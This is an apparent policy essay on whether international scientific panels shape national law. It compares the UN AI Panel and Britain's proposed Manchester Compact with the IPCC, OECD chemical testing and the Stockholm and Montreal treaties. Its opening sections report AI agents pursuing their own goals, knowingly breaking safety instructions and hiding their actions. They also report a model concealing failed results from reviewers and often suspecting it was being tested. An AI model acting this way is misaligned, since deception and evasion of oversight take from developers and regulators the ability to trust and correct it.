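
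The Panel's more obvious lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, which companies know how to fix. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, a problem that basic security measures would not solve. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would remain controllable.

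It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure at one company could spread across borders. It also reviewed how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity use incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. The body's mandate lets it go little further than this toward giving advice.

On 4 September, 17 days before the Panel's brief, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI about the breach. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary promises were still enough, and requested a reply by 18 September. The Panel's brief can't have prompted these questions, although it could have affected how ministers thought about them later.

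### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that governments should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact. All four resemble points that the UN Panel had made, but they also resemble points in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published twelve days before Burnham spoke.

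| Burnham's guardrail | UN Panel, July 2026 | MPs' committee, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking | Britain has no power to halt a deployment and too few controls on testing and containment |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Developers mostly choose which test results governments see | Britain has no mandatory incident reporting |
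| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Without such checks, safety largely depends on developers' goodwill | Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks | Misusing a model to cause harm should be a crime |

The match is too general to show which source Burnham's staff used, or whether they used either. The committee also opened a call for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. Burnham's proposal is very similar, and the Panel's July findings don't mention the G20.

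Burnham attributed the government's concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. He also cited a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the previous week and told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

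The most important document was probably the AI Security Institute's (2026) letter to Burnham, dated 29 November and published by the government the next day. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The Panel had similarly written in July that there were "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would follow instructions. But many AI researchers had been saying this for years, and the institute had plenty of new evidence of its own.

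In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85 per cent of runs it suspected it was being examined. The letter also reported Anthropic's estimate that AI had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The August figure is newer than the Panel's July report and bears directly on Burnham's main fear, that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement.

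The Prime Minister's Office did not mention the UN Panel in its announcement. Such an omission usually proves little, but Burnham had a reason to cite the Panel because he wanted a global agreement and 117 governments had voted to appoint its members. But he also needed the United States, which had voted against the appointments, so an official might have left the Panel out to avoid giving offence.

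The International AI Safety Report is more likely to have had some indirect influence, because the institute that wrote the letter also houses the report's secretariat. Staff who spend months helping to assemble evidence on loss of control will presumably remember it when they brief a prime minister. But the institute could just as easily have influenced the report.

Britain's proposal probably resulted mainly from the institute's own tests, its talks with companies and the cyberattack. Britain had also hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, well before the UN Panel existed, so it needed little persuasion to propose another international agreement. It also has fairly little to lose, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

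It is much too early to say whether the UN Panel will influence national policy. Its first report is five months old, and Costa Rica's non-binding strategy came fourteen months late. Suppose a panel that will eventually matter has a 5 per cent chance of visibly changing a law within five months, and a panel that won't matter has no chance. Someone who started at even odds and saw no such change should lower the probability that the panel will matter from 50 per cent to about 49. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones would give a similar result.

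The Panel's influence is also hard to detect in Britain because the country already has one of the best AI testing bodies in the world. A government without one would be a better test. It would be good evidence of influence if such a government took a new position on the Manchester Compact and its officials could point to the Panel finding that persuaded them. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

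### Objections to the Panel

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the Panel for defining AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build them. The OECD's original 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people had designed. Salvaggio thinks that dropping such phrases makes AI seem to come from nowhere, and that governments will repeat the omission in their policies. Salvaggio also argues that describing AI as an independent agent helps the industry, because warnings about a product's terrifying power advertise it.

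The best reply is that the rest of the Panel's report discusses developers at length. The Panel wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and it listed the dangers of leaving safety tests to them. Salvaggio even quotes a passage in which the Panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". A definition also doesn't have to assign responsibility. The EU AI Act's definition no longer refers to human-defined objectives either, but the Act puts duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems.

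Salvaggio's point would be stronger if a legislature copied the Panel's definition and left out such duties. It is also fair to call "learn from experience" a loose description of fitting a model to data. But the Panel wrote its definition to explain a technology to general readers, and it would make an odd basis for a statute.

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, considers the Panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, already work on AI. The Panel replies that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate for regular scientific assessments of AI. That distinction is reasonable, but the UN often adds new bodies. On the day the Panel released its report, the ITU helped announce another AI commission, co-chaired by Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce.

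Tony Oweke raised a more basic problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which came out in June, before the Panel had published anything. He argued that scientists need independence from governments to be credible, but that governments tend to ignore findings they had no part in producing. The IPCC deals with this by letting governments approve its summaries, but the UN Panel has no such step. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel, and richer countries firmly opposed this. Oweke had represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so his view partly reflects the position of the side that lost.

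Oweke also pointed out that the resolution creating the Panel did not specify how the Panel should set its own procedures, including its rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules matter because four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. Excluding such people would deprive the Panel of a lot of knowledge, since companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Publishing clear rules, as Britain requested, would be a less damaging remedy.

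Speed is the strongest argument for keeping governments out of the approval process. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about two months after the event, and nobody at the UN had to approve the findings. If governments had needed to agree on every sentence, the brief would probably have taken much longer, and the United States and China could have weakened passages about their own companies. The disadvantage is that no government has endorsed the findings, so any government can disown them.

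## What studies of the climate panel found

The UN Panel on AI is too new to have much of a record. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Canada and France had in mind when they proposed the body that became GPAI, gives a better idea of what a scientific assessment can achieve. Governments have received IPCC reports for more than thirty years, social scientists have studied the panel closely, and official documents connect at least one national law to one of its reports.

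### Governments at both ends of a report

The IPCC's members are governments, and they control the beginning and end of each report. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, describe the process, partly from observation of the meetings:

1. Governments decide whether to commission a report and when it is due. They then approve an outline with chapter titles and the main points.
2. Scientists, who volunteer their time, write the report. Governments comment on the second draft and on a draft summary for policymakers.
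3. Delegates and authors go through the summary line by line, usually for a week, until nobody objects.
4. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without discussing each line.

According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the authors attend the line-by-line session to keep any change to the summary consistent with the full report. In practice, delegates bargain a lot. Some have opposed the words "fossil fuel" in outlines. In 2014, several governments resisted a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, because it might have weakened their position in the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. John Broome, a philosopher who helped write one report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but became more co-operative when the authors threatened to resign.

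This process makes it awkward for a government to dispute a sentence it has approved, but approval commits it to very little. After the IPCC approved the summary of its 2018 report on global warming of 1.5 °C, the United States had a statement added to the minutes that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. Britain approved the same summary and changed its climate law within nine months.

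### From the 1.5 °C report to a British law

The Climate Change Act of 2008 required Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80 per cent from their 1990 level by 2050. In June 2019 ministers raised the target to 100 per cent, or net zero, which means the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits.

The business and energy department's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order* (2019) gives a simple account of why the government changed the target. The IPCC published its report, the government asked the Committee on Climate Change for advice "in response", the committee recommended net zero, and the government accepted. The 2008 Act created the committee, now called the Climate Change Committee, as an independent body. Ministers must obtain its advice before they change the target, and must publish their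 reasons if they depart from that advice.

Earlier documents complicate this account:

- December 2015: Governments adopt the Paris Agreement, which aims to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue 1.5 °C. They also ask the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C.
- March 2016: Andrea Leadsom, an energy minister, says the government believes it will need to put a net-zero goal into law.
- Autumn 2017: The government promises to do so "at an appropriate point in the future".
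- 17 April 2018: Claire Perry, the energy and clean growth minister, announces that the government will ask the committee for advice once the IPCC report is out.
- 8 October 2018: The IPCC publishes the report.
- 15 October 2018: Perry sends the request, which Scottish and Welsh ministers also sign.
- 2 May 2019: The committee recommends net zero by 2050.
- 12 June 2019: The prime minister, Theresa May, accepts the date.
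- 26 June 2019: A minister signs the order that changes the target.

The IPCC report can't have prompted the request, because Perry had announced almost six months earlier that she would make it. In her letter, published by BEIS (2018), she mentions the April announcement and says the CCC had recommended the review. The CCC was already waiting for the formal request when the report came out.

However, the IPCC report did determine when the government asked about a date for net zero. Evans (2018), in *Government asks when UK should hit net-zero emissions*, reported that the prime minister's office and the Treasury had resisted including the announcement in Perry's April speech. A minister with reluctant colleagues could more easily promise a review after a scientific report with a fixed date than one with no set date. Britain and the other parties to the climate talks had commissioned the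 report, so the influence went from governments to the IPCC and back.

The IPCC found that to limit warming to 1.5 °C, the world's carbon dioxide emissions should reach net zero by about 2050 and its emissions of all greenhouse gases by about 2070. The committee wanted Britain to reach net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050, about twenty years earlier than the IPCC's global date. It argued that Britain was rich, had emitted a great deal in the past and imported many goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere. According to the abstract of CCC's *Net Zero*, the committee also used ten new research projects and three expert advisory groups.

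### How much credit the report deserves

The case meets some of the five tests of influence unusually well. On timing, the report reached ministers before they chose 2050 as the net-zero date, though after they had accepted that Britain would eventually need a net-zero goal. The channel is better documented than in any of the AI cases, with a dated letter, a published reply and an order that followed the reply.

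The order's legal justification is more useful evidence here than its wording, which changes only one number, and that number isn't the IPCC's. The Act lets ministers change the target only after significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy. The Paris Agreement would have met the second condition, yet in BEIS's *The Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019* (2019), the minister relied only on "significant developments in scientific knowledge about climate change". This is mild evidence that the science mattered, although government lawyers may just have thought that justification legally safer.

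Most of the AI evidence was weakest on the cost test. *The UK becomes first major economy to set net-zero climate goal* (Evans, 2019) reports that the chancellor, Philip Hammond, warned that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion, or £50–70 billion a year. The committee had already put the cost at 1–2 per cent of national income, the same share Parliament had expected to pay for the 80 per cent target. So the government accepted a decision that its chancellor disliked.

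The political risk was much lower. May was about to leave office, and later governments would have to pay most of the cost. In 2018 polling, most voters, including most Conservative ones, had supported a net-zero goal. The House of Commons passed the order without a vote after a 90-minute debate, according to Utility Week.

Before 2018 the committee had estimated that a 1.5 °C limit would require Britain to cut its emissions by 86–96 per cent by 2050 and reach net zero later. It is therefore a reasonable guess that Britain would have set a target of around 90 per cent without the report. If so, the report and the advice that followed it raised the target by about ten percentage points.

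But the IPCC can't take credit for all ten. Physics World reported that school strikes, more than a thousand arrests at Extinction Rebellion protests in London, and a prime-time documentary by the broadcaster David Attenborough all preceded the committee's advice. Sweden had already set a net-zero date, and New Zealand was planning one. *From Green Crap to Net Zero* (Carter and Pearson, 2022) attributes the Conservatives' uneven climate record to their leaders' political incentives and party divisions.

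Carbon Brief, a climate news site, later asked Chris Skidmore, who signed the order, whether one moment, such as reading a scientific paper, had convinced him. He recalled an Antarctic research station that Britain had to abandon because of cracks in the ice, and a conversation with Attenborough. He also remembered telling campaign groups that net zero would probably fail if they called it inadequate. A minister's memory several years later is not a reliable guide to what his officials had read, but Skidmore's account suggests that the IPCC's influence came mainly through the committee.

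The report probably brought the decision forward and made it somewhat more ambitious. This is better evidence of influence on a national decision than there is so far for any of the AI networks.

The government followed the committee's advice less closely on the details. The committee had wanted Britain to meet the target without paying for emission cuts abroad, but the government kept that option. It also left international flights and shipping formally outside the target. When Britain adopted the tougher goal, it was already on course to miss its emission limits for 2023–32. In March 2025 Kemi Badenoch, by then the Conservative leader, disowned the target her party had passed (Evans 2025, *Factcheck*).

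### The rules for counting emissions

The IPCC's methodology reports are less famous than its assessments, but they may have changed more of what governments do every year. The IPCC's procedures list both kinds of report (IPCC, 2013). The most important methodology reports are guidelines for governments on compiling an inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions.

The basic method multiplies the amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas each unit of the activity releases. Suppose a country's drivers burn petrol containing 100,000 terajoules of energy in a year. The default factor in the 2006 guidelines is 69.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, so the country would report 6.93 million tonnes. Governments with little data can use default factors for most sources. Those with better data use national factors, or detailed models and measurements.

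Governments use the guidelines because treaties require them to. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to use methods that the IPCC had accepted. The Paris Agreement extended a similar duty to all its parties, and the detailed rules they adopted in 2018 specify the 2006 guidelines. Any government that reports under those rules needs officials who collect the right statistics and apply the IPCC's methods to them. This influence on how governments organise their work is much easier to establish than influence on a climate target, because a researcher can check a government's inventory to see which method it used.

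The IPCC's emissions guidelines are less impressive when compared with what would have happened without the panel. Governments that had promised to cut emissions would have needed a common way to count them anyway, and the OECD, which helped develop the first guidelines, might have produced something similar alone.

Rules for counting emissions can affect policy decisions, though they don't cut emissions themselves. In 2019 the British government loosened a legal limit by insisting on carrying forward a surplus of 88 million tonnes from an earlier carbon budget, against the committee's "unequivocal advice". Evans explained that the government worried that changes in how Britain counted emissions, mainly from peatland, would make its legal targets harder to meet. The IPCC had published additional guidance on wetlands in 2013.

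### Agreed science and national politics

Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, contributors to De Pryck and Hulme's *Influence* (2022), say it is far too simple to infer the IPCC's influence on policy from the timing of its reports. People who think the IPCC has changed policy usually point out that its first report, in 1990, preceded the UN climate convention of 1992, its second preceded the Kyoto Protocol, and its fifth preceded the Paris Agreement. Lidskog and Sundqvist cite earlier work by De Pryck, who concluded that people had claimed these causal links without showing them, and that the assumed influence was part of the IPCC's image of itself.

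They also describe an early, more favourable study by Shardul Agrawala, published in 1998. Agrawala thought that neither the convention nor Kyoto would have been possible without the IPCC. One piece of indirect evidence was that fossil fuel companies had paid lobby groups to look for weaknesses in the reports, which they would hardly have done if nobody in government cared about the reports. This argument is sensible, but it shows only that the companies expected the reports to matter, and they may have been more worried about public opinion than about ministers.

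The sceptics' most obvious evidence is that the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. Emissions might have grown even faster without the IPCC, so the increase doesn't prove that the panel failed. But it does show that governments can agree on the causes of a problem for decades without solving it.

Governments also respond differently to the same findings. Another chapter of the same book discusses a comparison by Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how societies decide which knowledge to trust. In the United States, parties with a stake in the outcome produce competing evidence and dispute it in public, often in court. British officials care more about whether the individual expert is trustworthy. Germans put more weight on getting all the relevant groups to agree. These are broad generalisations, but they help explain why scientific consensus settles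 arguments in some countries but provokes them in others.

India's reaction to the IPCC's 2007 report is a more concrete example. The report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers might disappear completely by 2035, even though the Indian government had challenged this during the review. India then commissioned its own glaciologists and set up a national network that some people called an "Indian IPCC". Brazil also created a national climate panel, partly because its scientists thought foreign models misrepresented how tropical forests absorb and release carbon.

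Russia is the clearest case of officials using experts to justify decisions already made. Elena Rowe found that Russian participants in the IPCC seemed to have no part in the main decisions on climate policy. Officials called on them to defend choices made for political and economic reasons, and to help with international negotiations.

David Victor, a political scientist who helped lead part of an IPCC report, went further than most of these critics. He argued that the IPCC had become largely irrelevant to climate policy because it sought consensus and avoided controversial subjects. The British case is a good reason to doubt this. But it fits a weaker version of the argument, since a national committee had to work out Britain's fair share, which the IPCC had not specified.

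### An American exit and a deadlock over dates

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. A month later his government voted against appointing the UN Panel on AI. American governments of both parties had approved IPCC summaries since 1990, and the science didn't change when Trump returned to office. The withdrawal is therefore strong evidence that one government's approval does little to constrain a later one.

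In November 2026 Trump claimed that the IPCC had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" its climate projections. Crosscheck's *Did the UN IPCC Withdraw or Debunk Climate Science?* (2026) found that independent researchers had updated a set of scenarios and that the IPCC had not abandoned anything.

The remaining members have found another way to limit the IPCC's influence, by arguing about its timetable. The next reports will lose most of their value if they appear after late 2028, when governments finish a formal review of their progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing some of them after the review. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on dates, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They also failed to agree on a budget.

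*Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported in November that scientists working on the reports had warned about the budget and the timetable in an open letter. By 4 December governments had settled the budget but not the timetable (Digital Journal, *Climate panel settles budget row but report deadlock persists*, 2026). The countries that want a delay may have honest reasons, such as giving researchers in poorer countries more time. But a government that dislikes a report's likely conclusions can also try to delay the report instead of disputing them.

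### What carries over to AI

In *What Has This Book Achieved?*, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) warn against assuming that the IPCC's design suits other problems just because it has lasted more than thirty years. Their warning seems right for AI, although some of the climate experience is still useful.

The British case suggests that an international report has more effect when a national body must turn it into advice and ministers must respond to that advice. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to give such advice on AI, but ministers have no comparable legal duty to consult it or to explain why they ignored it. India's experience suggests that governments will probably also distrust a report on AI if few of their own experts worked on it, particularly when its findings embarrass them.

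The IPCC's pace would be far too slow for AI. Its assessment cycles last six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If governments had commissioned an AI report on that schedule in December 2020, they would have approved its outline well before ChatGPT existed and might be receiving the text about now. The UN Panel reports every year and can publish briefs in between. The extra speed seems worth the reduced scientific scrutiny those briefs get, but one bad mistake could damage the Panel as the glacier claim damaged the IPCC.

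Access to evidence is a harder problem. India could send its own glaciologists to the Himalayas to check what the IPCC had written, but it can't examine a model that an American company is still testing in private. Governments know roughly how much petrol their drivers burn because they tax it, but few have comparable figures on how people and companies use AI. A common method for counting AI incidents would be the closest equivalent to the IPCC's inventory guidelines, but it would work only if companies had to report them.

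The biggest difference is that no treaty's members depend on the UN Panel's advice. Members of the climate convention regularly use the IPCC's work. They requested its 1.5 °C report and made following its inventory guidelines a legal duty. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance receives the Panel's reports but doesn't negotiate binding commitments, so a government can ignore the reports without breaking any commitment. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact might change this if its members agreed to disclose AI incidents and asked the Panel to define what they must disclose.

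## What studies of chemicals and ozone bodies found

The bodies most similar to the OECD's AI expert groups are the OECD's own chemicals expert groups. They write instructions for testing whether chemicals are safe, and a legally binding OECD decision requires governments to accept results from laboratories that follow them. Expert committees also have a formal role in two environmental treaties, the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. All of these bodies have changed what governments do, though scholars still disagree about how the ozone experts did so.

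### Why governments accept each other's tests

During the 1970s, governments began to require safety data before companies could sell new chemicals. The United States passed such a law in 1976, and the European Economic Community followed in 1979. If every country had insisted on its own test methods, companies would have had to repeat their experiments for each market.

The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) explains that the OECD Council's 1981 Decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data requires a government to accept safety data from another member country if the laboratory followed two sets of OECD standards. The Test Guidelines describe how to run each test, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover matters such as record-keeping. The system now includes all 38 OECD members and seven other countries, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*.

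The laboratory rules began in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration published its own in 1976. An American-led OECD expert group then adapted them. So a national regulator influenced the OECD before the OECD influenced other regulators, much as with the definition of an AI system. In the laboratory case, though, the Decision then gave every member a duty that American rules alone could not have created.

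Governments also needed some assurance that foreign laboratories were following the rules. In 1989 the OECD adopted a further act on how governments should inspect laboratories and recognise each other's inspections. The EEC accepted this act in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 28 July 1989* (1989).

### From expert group to regulator

Test Guideline 492B, which the OECD adopted in 2022, is a fairly typical product. It describes a test for whether a chemical damages eyes. Laboratories traditionally put the chemical into the eyes of live rabbits. Under 492B, they apply it to a layer of human cells that resembles the surface of the cornea, for several lengths of time, and measure how many cells survive. The result indicates whether the chemical causes serious eye damage, irritation or neither.

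A method like this reaches a regulator in roughly six steps:

1. A company or laboratory develops the method. In this case it was the cosmetics company L'Oréal.
2. National co-ordinators, who are mostly officials, decide whether to put it on the OECD's work plan.
3. Several laboratories run the method on the same chemicals, to check that they agree with one another and with what scientists already know about those chemicals.
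4. Experts from regulatory agencies, universities, industry and animal welfare groups comment on drafts, according to an OECD brochure.
5. The co-ordinators approve the text by consensus, and senior OECD bodies adopt it.
6. A company submits results from the test, and the regulator has to treat them as valid data.

If a Japanese laboratory uses 492B to test a new solvent that the manufacturer wants to sell in Canada, Canadian officials can't reject the data just because the test was done in Japan. They can still decide that the solvent is too dangerous or that they need other information. Norecopa's *OECD Guidelines for the testing of chemicals and related documents* warns readers not to confuse the guidelines with data requirements. The OECD's experts decide how to run an eye test, while each government decides whether to ask for one and how to act on the result.

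ICAPO (2026), an alliance of animal protection groups that takes part in the OECD's work, reported in August that a planned revision of the guideline would add a second test method, based on a tissue model called EpiOcular.

### What the shared tests save

The OECD's latest estimate is that its chemicals programme saves a net €309 million a year (*Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, 2019). The estimate is based mainly on April 2018 surveys of governments and three industries.

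About two thirds of the gross savings come from a single calculation about pesticides. Companies introduced 11 new pesticides a year, spent €21.5 million testing each one, and sold it in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. From the survey answers, the OECD assumed that without common methods each further region would have rejected 35 per cent of the data, so companies would have had to repeat those tests. The savings in the other 2.5 regions are therefore:

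11 × €21.5 million × 0.35 × 2.5 ≈ €207 million

Similar calculations give €61 million for biocides, such as disinfectants, and €45 million for new industrial chemicals. Smaller items bring the total to €318 million. The OECD then subtracted €8.4 million for its own staff and for the time and travel of national delegates. It also estimated that laboratories use about 32,700 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals.

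The obvious weakness is the 35 per cent rejection rate, which is a guess by companies that benefit from the programme about what would happen without it. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on this figure. If governments would have rejected only 10 per cent of the data, the pesticide savings would still be €59 million, about seven times the cost of the whole programme. It is harder to say what governments would have done otherwise, because the United States and Europe had good reasons to reach some agreement on testing even without the OECD.

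The OECD's previous estimate of the savings, published in 2010, was about €177 million. The new estimate is €132 million higher, but roughly €100 million of that increase comes from including biocides for the first time and assuming that companies sell pesticides in an additional half a region.

Nearly all the savings go to companies. The only saving the OECD counts for governments is €2.2 million from sharing pesticide reviews, and the programme costs nearly four times that. Governments evidently joined for trade reasons as well as administrative ones. A companion decision from 1982 refers to "mutual economic and trade advantages" and to OECD countries' shortage of test facilities and specialists.

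This is a clear case of experts changing how governments organise their work. It also affects some decisions, because regulators have to consider evidence they could otherwise have refused. The programme easily passes the tests of timing, wording and channel. The test of cost hardly applies, because governments had to give up little that they cared about and the advice made their chemical companies richer.

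### A committee whose advice can lead to a ban

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 deals with persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that last for years, build up in living things and travel far from where people used them. It initially covered twelve substances, including the insecticide DDT. Governments knew that scientists would identify others, so they created a review committee of 31 government-nominated experts.

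The committee considers each proposed substance in three stages. It first checks whether the chemical persists, accumulates, travels and causes harm. If so, the members write a risk profile to decide whether the problem needs global action. They then examine possible controls, including the cost and availability of alternatives, and recommend whether to ban or restrict the substance. The Conference of the Parties, where all the member governments meet, then decides.

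By autumn 2025 the conference had accepted all 22 of the committee's recommendations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of that year's committee meeting, *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). No AI body has a comparable record.

The record makes the committee look more powerful than it is, because it leaves out substances that never reached a recommendation. The committee spent ten years on one group of industrial chemicals, the short-chain chlorinated paraffins, before recommending action. At the 2025 meeting, most of those who spoke wanted to advance a group of brominated dioxins to the next stage. Members from China, India and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing, and the committee postponed its decision. The objections may have been sound, since data on many of the chemicals were missing. But when governments choose the experts, some political disagreements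 will appear as scientific ones.

### Chlorpyrifos and its 22 exemptions

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that can harm children's developing brains. The EU ended its approval in 2020 and then asked the rest of the world to do the same:

- 2021: The EU proposes listing chlorpyrifos under the Convention.
- January 2022: The committee agrees that it meets the screening criteria.
- September 2022: Some members question how severe its effects are, and the committee postpones the risk profile.
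- October 2023: The committee adopts the risk profile.
- September 2024: It recommends that governments list the chemical.
- May 2025: The conference agrees to eliminate production and use, with exemptions.
- June 2026: The European Commission adds the ban to the EU's law on persistent pollutants.

The committee had recommended exemptions for seven uses, but the conference allowed 22, as the Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025) complained. Delegates had rejected a general exemption for farming, then negotiated exemptions for particular combinations of crops and pests. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reported that Russia asked for an exemption for rapeseed, and Costa Rica for pineapple, after the conference had begun. Many governments cited food security and a lack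 of proven alternatives.

The exemptions last only five years, so the committee may still get most of what it wanted. But the experts had no chance to review the additional exemptions. When the committee next met, Timo Seppälä, its Finnish member, said several countries had not checked how they used the listed chemicals until after the committee had finished its recommendations. Lamin Jaiteh of the Gambia accepted that politics would differ from the science and urged colleagues to brief their national delegates. An observer from South Africa said the conference seemed to have undone the committee's work.

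The ban should bind most governments by the end of 2026, a year after the UN formally notifies them. The exact date is uncertain. COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention* gives 9 October 2026, but the United Nations treaty record lists two notices about the 2025 amendments, dated 9 October and 16 December 2025.

A law is stronger evidence of the committee's influence if the government had to change its policy to adopt it. The EU law on chlorpyrifos, which sets a trace limit of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram according to ChemRadar's *EU Formally Lists Chlorpyrifos under POPs Regulation* (2026), is weak evidence because the EU had stopped approving the pesticide before it asked the committee to review it. India is a much better test. Its farmers use chlorpyrifos on rice, cotton and sugarcane, and its pesticide manufacturers campaigned against the proposal with government support,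 according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*.

### Opting out, opting in and blocking

The new listing does not automatically bind India. It is one of the countries that declared, when they joined the Convention, that no new ban would apply to them until they accepted it. Other governments have a year to opt out.

Korea also chose to opt in. In 2023, governments agreed to ban three chemicals under the Convention, and the bans took effect for most members in February 2025. Korea accepted them only in April 2026 and was bound by them from 28 July, according to the United Nations' *République de Corée : acceptation d'amendements à l'annexe A* (2026). That was 17 months later than most members.

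One of the three was UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. Several governments opted out of that ban because they were waiting for aircraft that contained the chemical. Ethiopia then proposed a new exemption for some aircraft tapes and adhesives. The conference agreed in 2025, the first time it had reopened a listing in this way, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Many delegates insisted that the decision shouldn't become a precedent.

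These escape routes weaken the bans, but they may also explain why the committee's recommendations always succeed. A government that can refuse a ban for itself has less reason to block it for everyone. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a separate treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, governments must agree to each listing by consensus, and none can opt out. They have repeatedly failed to list chrysotile asbestos, despite accepting that it meets all the criteria, even though a listing wouldn't ban it and would only require exporting countries to respect an importing country's informed decision about it.

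At the same two-week gathering in May 2025, governments agreed to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention but could not agree to list it under the Rotterdam Convention. The conventions' different rules probably don't explain all of this, since some governments may have thought a second listing unnecessary. But the quality of the science can't easily explain the contrast.

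### Three explanations of the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1999. In 1990 they decided to phase them out completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

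Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while the science was unsettled. The Antarctic ozone hole, which many people think prompted the agreement, had been reported by British researchers in 1985, but its cause was still uncertain and the negotiators had agreed to set it aside. Some of the other evidence had become less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Scholars have therefore had to explain why governments acted despite the uncertainty.

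Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credited an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. They circulated findings, advised governments and worked from positions in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the State Department and the UN Environment Programme. The American government, where they had good access, wanted cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the European Community, where they had less access, preferred to freeze production.

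This account explains well how a technical theory became the policy of a sceptical administration. Some of Ronald Reagan's cabinet opposed strong controls, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses instead. Officials who understood the chemistry could answer such objections from inside the government. But Britain had some of the world's best ozone scientists and still resisted large cuts. Haas could reply that those scientists lacked access to ministers. It is just as plausible that ministers were protecting ICI, a big British manufacturer of CFCs.

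In *Ozone Discourses*, Karen Litfin (1994) doubted that agreement among scientists had so much influence, because the same findings could support a freeze, a large cut or more research. Litfin emphasized "knowledge brokers", often officials below the top level, who selected findings and presented them in terms that politicians could use. EPA staff, for instance, drew attention to the chlorine building up in the air. They calculated that the world would have to cut CFC emissions by about 85 per cent just to stop the concentration from rising. This calculation didn't require scientists to settle how much ozone would disappear.

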